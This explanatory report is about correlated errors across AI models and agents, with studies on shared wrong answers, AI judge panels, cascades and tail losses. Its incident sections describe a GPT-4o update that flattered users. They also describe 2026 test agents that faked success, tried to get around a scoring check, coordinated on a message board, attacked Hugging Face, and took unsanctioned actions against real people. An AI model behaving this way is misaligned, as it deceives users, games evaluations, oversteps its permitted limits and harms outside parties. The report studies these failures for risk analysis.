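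Different product names also don't guarantee that two models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. Unrelated random rankings would have left out only 0.3%. But accurate rankings also overlap. If all 20 firms had ranked the applicants perfectly for the same job, 75% would have got no interview. The 20% figure is therefore evidence that the models ranked applicants similarly, but it doesn't show that they made the same mistakes.

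### The dispute over baselines

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that estimates of excess agreement depend on the researcher's choices. Garg co-wrote the study of wrong answers and Raghavan co-wrote the hiring model, both of which helped start this line of research.

The 33% baseline for Helm assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option, which is often untrue. If three-quarters of the models that miss a question choose the same wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two, then two unconnected models that both miss it will agree 59% of the time, almost exactly the average on Helm.

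Differences in question difficulty can make two models' errors correlated even when the models have no connection to each other. If half the questions on a test are easy, with a 10% error rate, and half are hard, with a 50% error rate, two models whose errors are independent on every question will both be wrong on (0.1² + 0.5²)/2, or 13%, of them. Each model's overall error rate is 30%, so a researcher who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 9%. The correlation between their errors is 0.19.

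To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it. It gives the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counted as a difficult one. They then subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and measured the correlation between what was left for each pair of models.

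Without the difficulty term, the correlations were strongly positive, as in earlier studies. With it, they were much smaller, and some on Helm were slightly negative. This drop may not mean that most of the apparent monoculture was illusory, because the results depend on which models are included. When the researchers fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, even though those models probably share much of their design and training data. The correlation between those same models rose as the researchers added other companies' models to the data.

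This happened because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own errors. If every model in the data misses a question because of a shared flaw, the method classes the question as hard and treats the shared errors as expected. It therefore works worst when the models are most alike. Jo and colleagues also proved that any pattern of joint errors can look independent if the questions are described in enough detail. Test results alone can't show which kinds of agreement to treat as expected, so a researcher has to decide.

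Researchers could not tell whether the models on HELM were independent or too similar for their method to detect the similarity. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two groups, which corresponded more closely to who built the models than to which kinds of questions they answered well. The researchers concluded that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models.

The baseline matters more for identifying the cause of a loss than for estimating its size. If two models approve the same fraudulent payment, the company loses the same amount whether the payment was hard to recognise as fraud or the models had learned from the same data. A different model could help if the cause was shared training data, but not if the payment would fool any model. Difficulty also limits how far test results apply elsewhere. In the example with easy and hard questions, removing either half would reduce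 the correlation from 0.19 to zero. A company whose cases are easier or more uniform than the test questions could therefore have a very different error correlation.

### Forecasts and legal questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

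Those correlations are much weaker evidence than they appear to be, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors correlated whatever the forecasts are. Consider two forecasters who each pick a number between 0 and 1 completely at random, on questions where half the answers are yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

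(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

The errors of two random number generators would therefore be about as correlated as those of Claude and Gemini. Comparing forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this problem. Spiro also compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research, but that research probably calculated the correlations differently.

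Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared error. All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points. He also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters after the launch of ChatGPT. He found none, but his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated.

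*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper gives no chance baseline for this figure, and the right baseline depends on how the researchers calculated it. If 87% is how often pairs of models agreed, choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models choosing at random would average 67%.

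Some questions would have misled any model. The hardest included questions about documents the models hadn't received, a court ruling issued after their training, and questions where the right answer was "both" or "none". Shared errors still made voting less accurate. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent and their average accuracy had stayed at about 75%. The best model alone was right on 90.5%.

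A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), used a better baseline that accounts for each model's preference for particular answer options. It found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident wrong answers to hard science questions. But it covered only 46 questions, and one comparison rests on 12 shared wrong answers, too few for a firm conclusion.

### Panels of AI judges

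Developers often use AI models as judges to grade other models' output, and combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. Each had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took the majority answer as correct.

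The average error correlation between pairs of the nine AI judges was 0.39, which makes their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes by the formula for the effective number of decisions. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, with the same error rates, the expected number would have been far below one. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

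Kohli's treatment of difficulty partly answers Jo and colleagues. He measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, so the models' errors couldn't influence it. When he shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. It would have stayed the same if difficulty were the only cause. However, the questions that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for AI models. Samples of human answers to the same items were worth four to six independent votes, which suggests that the models have more in common with one another than people do.

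In this test, a judge is "wrong" when it disagrees with most of the people, and some of the items are ambiguous. In about half of their mistakes on the 51 items, the judges called something a contradiction when most people hadn't. The models may share a broader definition of contradiction, which would account for many of the errors. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the same nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two responses and the answers are fixed.

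In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together they were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. The errors of a panel of ten judges built from five much less accurate open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.21.

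Hossain and colleagues adjusted the results for question difficulty, which they measured using the open-weight models' errors. The average error correlation between pairs of frontier models (the most capable ones) barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is a weak test, because the frontier and open-weight models made largely different mistakes, with an error correlation of only 0.07. The open-weight models' errors are therefore a poor measure of which questions are hard for a frontier model, and adjusting for them could hardly have changed the result.

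Errors in the answer key could also make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of questions and each model is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Each model would then appear to be wrong about 8% of the time, roughly as often as the frontier judges. On most of the questions with a wrong key, all the models would appear to be wrong together, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33. That is less than 0.56, but it might help explain why more accurate models repeatedly appear to share more of their errors, because faults in the key account for more of the apparent errors as real ones become rarer. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random for the open-weight panel, with little effect, but those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so label errors would matter much less for them.

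Using models from different providers seems to make their errors only slightly more independent. In the RewardBench results, frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was only 0.05 higher between models from the same company than between models from different companies. Manrique and colleagues found that models' answers were more alike when the models were similarly capable than when they came from the same provider.

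### Repeated runs of one model

AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. If each answer were off by a random amount, asking 30 times and averaging would remove most of the error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions.

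They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1 and an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2. They split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, cⱼ is the additional error it makes on question j every time, and uⱼₖ is the random part of its k-th answer to that question.

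Suppose the true number is 10,000 and a model's answers centre on 1 million. One run gives 500,000, which is 1.7 orders of magnitude too high, and another gives 2 million, which is 2.3 too high. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale gives 1 million, which is still 2 orders of magnitude too high. Averaging more runs wouldn't remove this error, because the model's answers centre on the wrong number.

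How much averaging helps therefore depends on the shares of the variation that come from cⱼ and uⱼₖ. If A is the variance of cⱼ between questions and B is the average variance of uⱼₖ within a question, the correlation between two answers from the same model is A/(A + B), and the average of N answers has a variance of A + B/N. For the typical model, the correlation was 0.906. If one answer has a variance of 1, the average of 30 answers has a variance of 0.906 + 0.094/30, or 0.909, which is the same reduction as averaging only 1.1 independent answers.

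| Test | Correlation, same model | Correlation, different models | Reduction in error from averaging 30 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main set, 529 questions | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| Science Olympiad, 500 questions | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.0% |
| Objects in containers, 15 questions | 0.73 | 0.37 | 2.1% |

The last column gives the result for the median model. On the main set, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79% if each model's answers had scattered evenly around the true value.

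The answers still passed a direct test of independence. Knowing that one run on a question came out above the model's usual answer barely helps predict the next run. Correlations between the runs' deviations from that usual answer ranged from −0.01 to 0.03 across the models. As with borrowers in the credit model, the runs are independent once the common factor is known. Here, that factor is the error they share on the question.

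Jo and colleagues' objection is weaker here than for multiple-choice tests, because these errors have a direction and different models tended to err in the same one. Difficulty alone makes errors larger, but it gives two unconnected models no reason to err in the same direction.

Subtracting the true value from both estimates seems to have created some of the correlation, as it did with the forecasts, since every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. But after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the correlation between two models' average errors on each question was still between 0.60 and 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key weren't the main cause either. The researchers flagged only 5.5% of questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing these changed little. Misleading questions and training on similar text both remain possible explanations.

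When copies of a model discussed their answers in teams of five, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93% after three rounds, but the error the copies shared on each question was practically unchanged. Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model. However, none of the 4,928 combinations the researchers tried was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

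The models in this study were fairly small, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in those that had it. With extended reasoning on, the shared error might be smaller, or a model's estimates might vary more from one run to the next.

### Evidence on current models

The studies differ in how recent their models are and how they handle difficult questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested the widest range of recent models.

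| Study | Models | Allowance for hard or misleading questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | 349 on Hugging Face and 71 on Helm, including Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Baseline treats wrong options as equally tempting |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | None |
| Kohli | Nine, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Disagreement among human annotators |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters | Removes the effect of the size of the true answer |
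| Manrique and colleagues | 15, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | None for the 87% figure |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5, three Gemini models and five open-weight models | Errors of the open-weight models |
| Tieman and Markou | 38, including GPT-5.6 | How often other models choose the same wrong answer |

Tieman and Markou had each of the 38 models answer questions from ten tests five times. To allow for tempting wrong options, they estimated how often any two models would agree on a wrong answer to a question from the answers of the other 36. They then expressed each pair's excess agreement as a share of the largest excess possible. The average excess was 17% for the models whose writing was most alike and 9% for those whose writing differed most. (They judged likeness by how much a file-compression program gained from processing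 two models' texts together.)

These figures are much lower than the main results of the other studies, though the measures aren't directly comparable. They may still overestimate monoculture. The baseline is the product of the two models' overall error rates, so some of the excess could come from questions that are hard for every model.

Evidence on recent models is limited. The error correlation of 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 comes from 400 questions, and each model got only about 30 of them wrong. The correlation was 0.60 on 300 questions from another test, about which response is safer. The companies behind all three models have since released newer ones, which none of these studies covered.

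### Errors on different cases

Nearly all of this research tests whether two models, or two runs of one model, fail on the same question. But a company's total loss depends more on whether one model fails on many of the company's cases at once.

When 10,000 customers ask a company's AI agent essentially the same question, it gives 10,000 versions of one answer. At a correlation of 0.9, these are equivalent to about 1.1 independent decisions.

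The evidence is more reassuring for cases that differ. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. He detected no pattern when he drew one model's answers independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

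A company usually writes one prompt and applies it to every case, so a poor prompt can raise the error rate on all of them, much as a bad day does in the common-shock example. Ali's test kept each model fixed, so it could not detect errors that begin when a supplier changes the model.

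## Do AI agents built on one model fail together?

Agents built on one model sometimes fail together, but the model is only one thing they may share. They may also run on the same servers, follow the same instructions or read each other's messages. In recorded cases, the proportion of requests or agents that went wrong ranged from far below 1% to more than 90%.

### How one flaw reaches many agents

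*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain behind an AI agent. A developer trains a model, one or more other companies adapt it, and a business such as a bank then uses it. Each company can introduce risks that the next one doesn't know about. Few companies supply the models at the start of this chain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on just three providers.

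A flaw can spread in at least five ways, and each has its own limits:

| What the agents share | How a flaw reaches them | What can limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | Every copy has learned the same mistake | Tasks that never bring the mistake out |
| Update | The developer replaces the model for many customers at once | Staged releases, and customers who stay on older versions |
| Servers | A fault in the machines or their software spoils the answers | Copies of the model that run elsewhere |
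| Instructions | A company gives all its agents the same faulty prompt | Different prompts for different jobs |
| Messages | One agent's wrong output becomes another's input | Restrictions on which agents can read each other's output |

Random word choice also makes copies of one model behave differently. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that this helps little if the model is consistently wrong. It matters more for rare behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 100, and only chance determines which run, 100 copies are very unlikely to all do it at once.

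Giving agents different tasks and tools can be a better safeguard. An agent without permission to make payments can't make a wrong one, whatever its model has learned. But companies often use agents because the same task comes up thousands of times, so the agents within one company tend to have similar tools and instructions. Agents at different companies differ more.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

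A staged release limits the damage only if someone notices the fault in the first group of users. In 2025, OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on a small group and then released it more widely because those users liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened after the release.

The update reached ChatGPT's users on 24 and 25 April. It made the model flatter them and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days from the start of the release, with the prompt change coming a little over three days in.

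OpenAI didn't say what share of users or conversations the fault affected. It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. A very large number of people probably used the new version, but many conversations give a model no occasion to flatter anyone.

OpenAI's own tests of the model's behaviour had also looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions in the trial. Those reactions were a poor check because the update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the flattery. The trial relied on the same kind of ratings, so behaviour that the training had encouraged tended to score well.

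OpenAI also believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. Testing them one at a time could not have revealed a combined effect.

The update affected conversations rather than payments, and OpenAI gave no estimate of financial losses. But a refund agent with a similar fault might approve customers' requests too readily. Its mistakes would all favour the customer, so they wouldn't cancel out.

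### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

In August and September 2025, three technical faults made answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse, although the models themselves hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives more detail about their reach than OpenAI gave about its update:

| Fault | Reach | Time from start to fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days, and up to two weeks more to install the fix everywhere |
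| Misconfigured servers that produced stray characters and errors in code | No figure; three models affected | 8 days |
| A compiler bug that sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | No figure; one model confirmed, two more suspected | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |

The first fault began on 5 August and stayed small until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one request misrouted.

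Customers could also reach Sonnet 4 through Amazon and Google. The share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, compared with 16% on Anthropic's own. All three offered the same model, so a customer's exposure to this fault depended on which servers handled their requests. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, came from the model itself and would have occurred on any server.

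The same error rate can mean a few bad answers for many users or many bad answers for a few. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 0.8% of requests go wrong and each user sends 100. If the errors are independent, about 55% of users get at least one bad answer, but only about one in 6,000 gets more than five. If the routing is completely sticky, one user in 125 gets 100 bad answers and nobody else gets any. A company whose agent needs 100 requests to finish a job could lose the whole job under sticky routing.

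Anthropic released changes to small groups first and ran standard tests, but neither step caught these faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores barely moved. Users complained from early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The three faults then overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so errors with shared causes looked random. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

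Like the old code at Knight Capital, the compiler bug lay dormant until a later change activated it. In December 2024 Anthropic had worked around a related problem, and the workaround happened to hide the deeper bug as well. The following August, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the original problem, and this exposed the bug.

### Agents that misbehaved together in 2026

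Two incidents in July 2026 are the best evidence so far of how agents behave when many run at once. Both happened during tests of hacking skill, and the agents had far more freedom to cause harm than a customer-service agent would have.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on one such test. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 eventually used the resulting message board. About 700 of those later attacked Hugging Face, the AI platform, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The attack began on 11 July and ended two days later, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

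The agents shared more than the message board. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributed only about 5% of it to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents had also been given tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

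The agents also shared a false belief. Within hours, agents had found a way to fake success, but they concluded from a research paper on the test that the scoring included a check that would expose them. OpenAI hadn't included that check. Agents on the board passed the belief to newcomers, and METR thinks most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began was efforts to get around the nonexistent check. One error clearly directed the work of hundreds of agents, but it's less clear how much it spread through messages, since an agent could have reached the same conclusion by reading the paper.

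The other incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested seven models on the same hacking challenge in 122 runs. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. The behaviour began on 25 July. A security alert exposed it on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

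The two incidents give very different shares, depending on which agents one counts:

| Group | Agents or runs | Joined the attack or took unsanctioned action | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents launched | Tens of thousands | About 700 | Under 4% |
| OpenAI agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 700 | 58% |
| OpenAI agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | At least 480 | Over 90% |
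| AISI runs, all models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| AISI runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI runs with GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI runs with the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

METR's 58% for OpenAI's agents isn't directly comparable with AISI's 8%. The 58% leaves out every agent that never found the message board, whereas the 8% covers all of AISI's runs. Among all the agents OpenAI launched, the share is below 8%. METR also counted only participation in one attack, while AISI counted any action outside the limits of the test. The models, tasks and safeguards differed too.

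The 90% figure suggests that the agents on the board were far from independent, but it doesn't measure how much they influenced each other. Agents mostly found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so those 533 were probably more willing to join an attack than the others. Messages clearly had some influence. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents agreed to fail their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR's investigators warn that the AI tools they relied on heavily to read the records were often unreliable.

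All 700 agents responded to the same opportunity, so the incident is closer to one observation of a group than to 700 observations of individual agents. Running the same agents on the same impossible tasks with no way to communicate would help separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the model and the tasks.

AISI's results are more mixed. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs that showed this behavior, compared with the three or four expected if the model had made no difference. But 34 of its 43 runs did not show the behavior, so agents with the same model and the same challenge often behaved differently.

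The earlier method for a changing error rate divides the variance of the misbehaviour rate across models by p(1 − p), which here gives a correlation of roughly 0.1. That would be the correlation between two runs of the same model for someone who didn't know which of the seven it was. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 10 runs, and chance differences between the models inflate it.

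Those 10 runs weren't independent either. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt also made it look as though the agent had to exceed the permitted limits to succeed. That mistake isn't a full explanation, because some agents broke the limits without it. But in both incidents, a fault in the task reached many agents at once, as a poor prompt would in an ordinary company.

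### Losses that feed on each other

Nagaraj and Lee extended their model of a common shock to agents that respond to one another. Each agent now has a loss of its own, which includes any common shock, and adds part of what its peers lose:

agent's loss = own loss + λ × (average loss of the other agents)

The number λ (lambda) measures deference, or how strongly an agent follows its peers. It is at least 0 and less than 1. To find the average loss across all the agents, write X for the average of their own losses and L for the average of their total losses. Each agent counts equally often among the others' peers, so the average of all the peer averages is L. Therefore

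L = X + λL, which gives L = X/(1 − λ)

An extra €1 of loss leads other agents to add λ euros, which leads to a further λ² euros, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − λ) euros. The average loss doubles if λ is 0.5 and becomes ten times as large if λ is 0.9.

This multiplies a common shock but doesn't create one. If the agents' own losses are independent, they still average out, so the company loses more but can budget for the loss.

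The result changes if λ varies. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents, each built on a different model, with independent losses that average €1 per agent a day. On a normal day λ is 0.2, so the average total loss is €1.25 per agent, or €12,500 for the company. On one day in 100, perhaps because of an unusual rush of work, the agents rely more on each other and λ rises to 0.8. The average total loss is then €5 per agent, or €50,000 for the company, even though the agents' own losses still average €1.

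The expected shortfall over the worst 1% of days is €5 per agent, compared with an expected loss of about €1.29, and adding more agents wouldn't narrow this gap. The varying deference acts as a common factor even though the agents share no model, prompt or tool, so using different models wouldn't solve the problem. Dividing the agents into separate groups would solve it only if their bad days came at different times, which is unlikely when a whole market is in trouble.

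Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that deference rises under stress, but no experiment has yet tested this. Their formula also assumes that agents pass losses on to each other and never correct them. An agent that reads another agent's work might catch a mistake. If this happened often enough, λ would be negative, and at −0.5 the average loss would fall by a third. The copies' shared error remained in Fortuna and Bertalanič's discussion experiment, which is a reason for doubt, but a reviewer with different information might do better.

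### When a fault spreads from agent to agent

A fault can also spread from one agent to another. Nagaraj and Lee model this with agents connected at random. If each agent has c connections on average, and a fault passes along each one with probability q, an affected agent passes the fault to about β = cq others. The fault dies out after reaching a limited number of agents if β is below 1, but may reach a large share of them if β is above 1.

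The size of a large outbreak follows from asking which agents escape. Let S be the share of agents affected. An agent escapes only if the fault doesn't reach it from any affected agent, and in a large random network the chance of that is e^(−βS). The share affected must therefore satisfy

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

S is also the chance that a fault starting in one random agent becomes a large outbreak. For a very large number of agents, the results are:

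| β | Average number affected | Share affected in a large outbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | No large outbreak |
| 0.9 | 10 | No large outbreak |
| 1.1 | Grows with the number of agents | 18% |
| 1.2 | Grows with the number of agents | 31% |
| 2 | Grows with the number of agents | 80% |

A small change in β near the threshold can greatly change how many agents a fault affects. Among 100,000 agents, a fault affects about 10 on average when β is 0.9, but could affect about 18,000 when β is 1.1. At the threshold, the number affected has a heavy tail. If there are many more than 10,000 agents, a fault has about an 8% chance of reaching more than 100 of them and still has about a 0.8% chance of reaching more than 10,000.

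Agents can pass on a fault through technical links, such as shared tools or passwords, or through messages that persuade another agent to act. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, an affected agent passes the fault to an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through messages. Neither route alone would cause a large outbreak, so a company that checked only its technical links would think it was safe. Together, the two routes give a β of 1.2, and an outbreak could reach 31% of the agents.

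Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can then spread the fault in both ways. If it can only pass on the message, the outcome depends on the larger of the two numbers, and the fault in the example dies out. Nagaraj and Lee prefer to add them, partly because agents often write to a shared workspace, where a persuaded agent's work can spread the fault to others.

Dividing the agents into ten equal groups with no links between them would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to a tenth of its former size. The groups must also be unable to exchange messages, because separating the technical systems does not limit an outbreak that messages alone can sustain.

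The attack on Hugging Face resembles this model only loosely. In the model, each agent passes the fault to a few random neighbours, but the message board let one agent reach every other agent that read it, so a board could spread a mistake much faster than the model implies. METR didn't estimate how many others each agent recruited, so the incident provides no value for β.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

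Financial experiments on herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others, offer some evidence about λ. In 2025, Hansen and Lee repeated a well-known herding experiment with language models in place of the finance professionals who originally took part. They found that the models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which traders follow the crowd against their own information, occurred in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

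These results suggest that λ is low for a model without special instructions. It rose when the researchers told the models to maximise profit. The models then followed the crowd more often both when this was profitable and when it wasn't, though they still missed most of the profitable opportunities to do so. An operator who gives all its agents the same instructions could therefore raise their deference unintentionally.

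Another part of the experiment shows why agents that herd little can still make correlated errors. Hansen and Lee swapped the colours that labelled the private information, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. The probabilities stayed the same and the models received them in full. Yet about a quarter of all decisions became plain errors, such as buying on bad news, and herding increased. Hansen and Lee think the models had picked up the human convention that green is good. Agents that misread a label this way would make the same mistake even without seeing each other's decisions.

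Experiments with simulated asset markets have produced conflicting results about how AI traders behave as a group. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that prices usually stayed close to what the asset was worth, without the booms and busts that human traders produce. This held whether all the traders used one model or different models competed. But the AI traders' final results were more alike than people's, so they made fewer large mistakes and also traded in less varied ways. A market that is stable because its traders all value an asset correctly could become unstable if they all misvalue it.

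*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that its AI traders had human-like biases, including a strong tendency to expect recent price movements to continue, and that these biases affected the stability of the market. Changing the traders' prompts changed their behaviour. Prompts might therefore help correct a bias, but a flaw in a shared prompt could also affect every trader at once.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that different models traded very differently, and suggested that earlier markets might have looked stable because their traders weren't varied enough. Its markets had six traders and ran for 50 periods, so they can't show how thousands of agents would behave.

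## What do loss records and insurers say about the largest losses?

Records of bank losses and data breaches suggest that the largest events can be so big that past averages predict future losses poorly. Nobody seems to have published a comparable record for AI agents. Insurers have confirmed few AI losses so far, and their warnings about very large ones are based on scenarios and expert opinion.

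### Banks' operational losses

Banks' operational losses include software failures, so they are among the closest available data to losses from automated decisions. Researchers often measure how heavy the tail is by fitting a power law and estimating its exponent, a. If a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews the evidence, including a 2004 study by Marco Moscadelli of data collected by the Basel Committee. Moscadelli found exponents between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight lines of banking business. Six were below 1, but only two were significantly below it.

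The difference between 0.7 and 1.2 matters a great deal. Suppose a bank records only losses of at least $1 million, and these follow a power law up to some ceiling:

| Exponent | Chance of a loss ten times larger | Average loss, $1 billion ceiling | Average loss, $100 billion ceiling | Average loss, no ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1/5 as likely | $24 million | $103 million | Infinite |
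| 1.0 | 1/10 as likely | $7.9 million | $12.5 million | Infinite |
| 1.2 | 1/16 as likely | $4.7 million | $5.5 million | $6 million |

With an exponent of 0.7, a loss ten times larger is only five times rarer. Each tenfold step therefore adds about twice as much to the average as the step before, and the average depends mostly on the largest possible loss. With an exponent of 1.2, each step adds less than the one before, so the largest possible loss has little effect on the average.

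Real losses have a ceiling because the amount of money in the world is finite. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that models with an infinite average fit many actual losses better, and that adding a ceiling can give misleading results. In the first row of the table, the choice of ceiling changes the average more than fourfold.

The ten largest operational losses of 2017 came to more than $11.6 billion worldwide, according to *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* (2019). *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) lists earlier losses of $2.6 billion at Sumitomo in 1996 and €4.9 billion at Société Générale in 2008. Both came from traders who had hidden their positions, not from software making many small decisions. Bank records are therefore good evidence that operational losses can be heavy-tailed, but weaker evidence about automated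 decisions.

### Data breaches

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 data breaches reported between 2000 and November 2008, mainly in the United States. They measured each breach by the number of identities exposed, such as credit card numbers and medical files. Above about 70,000 identities, breach sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. The largest breach, at the retailer TJX, probably exposed more than 90 million identities, and the next largest 40 million.

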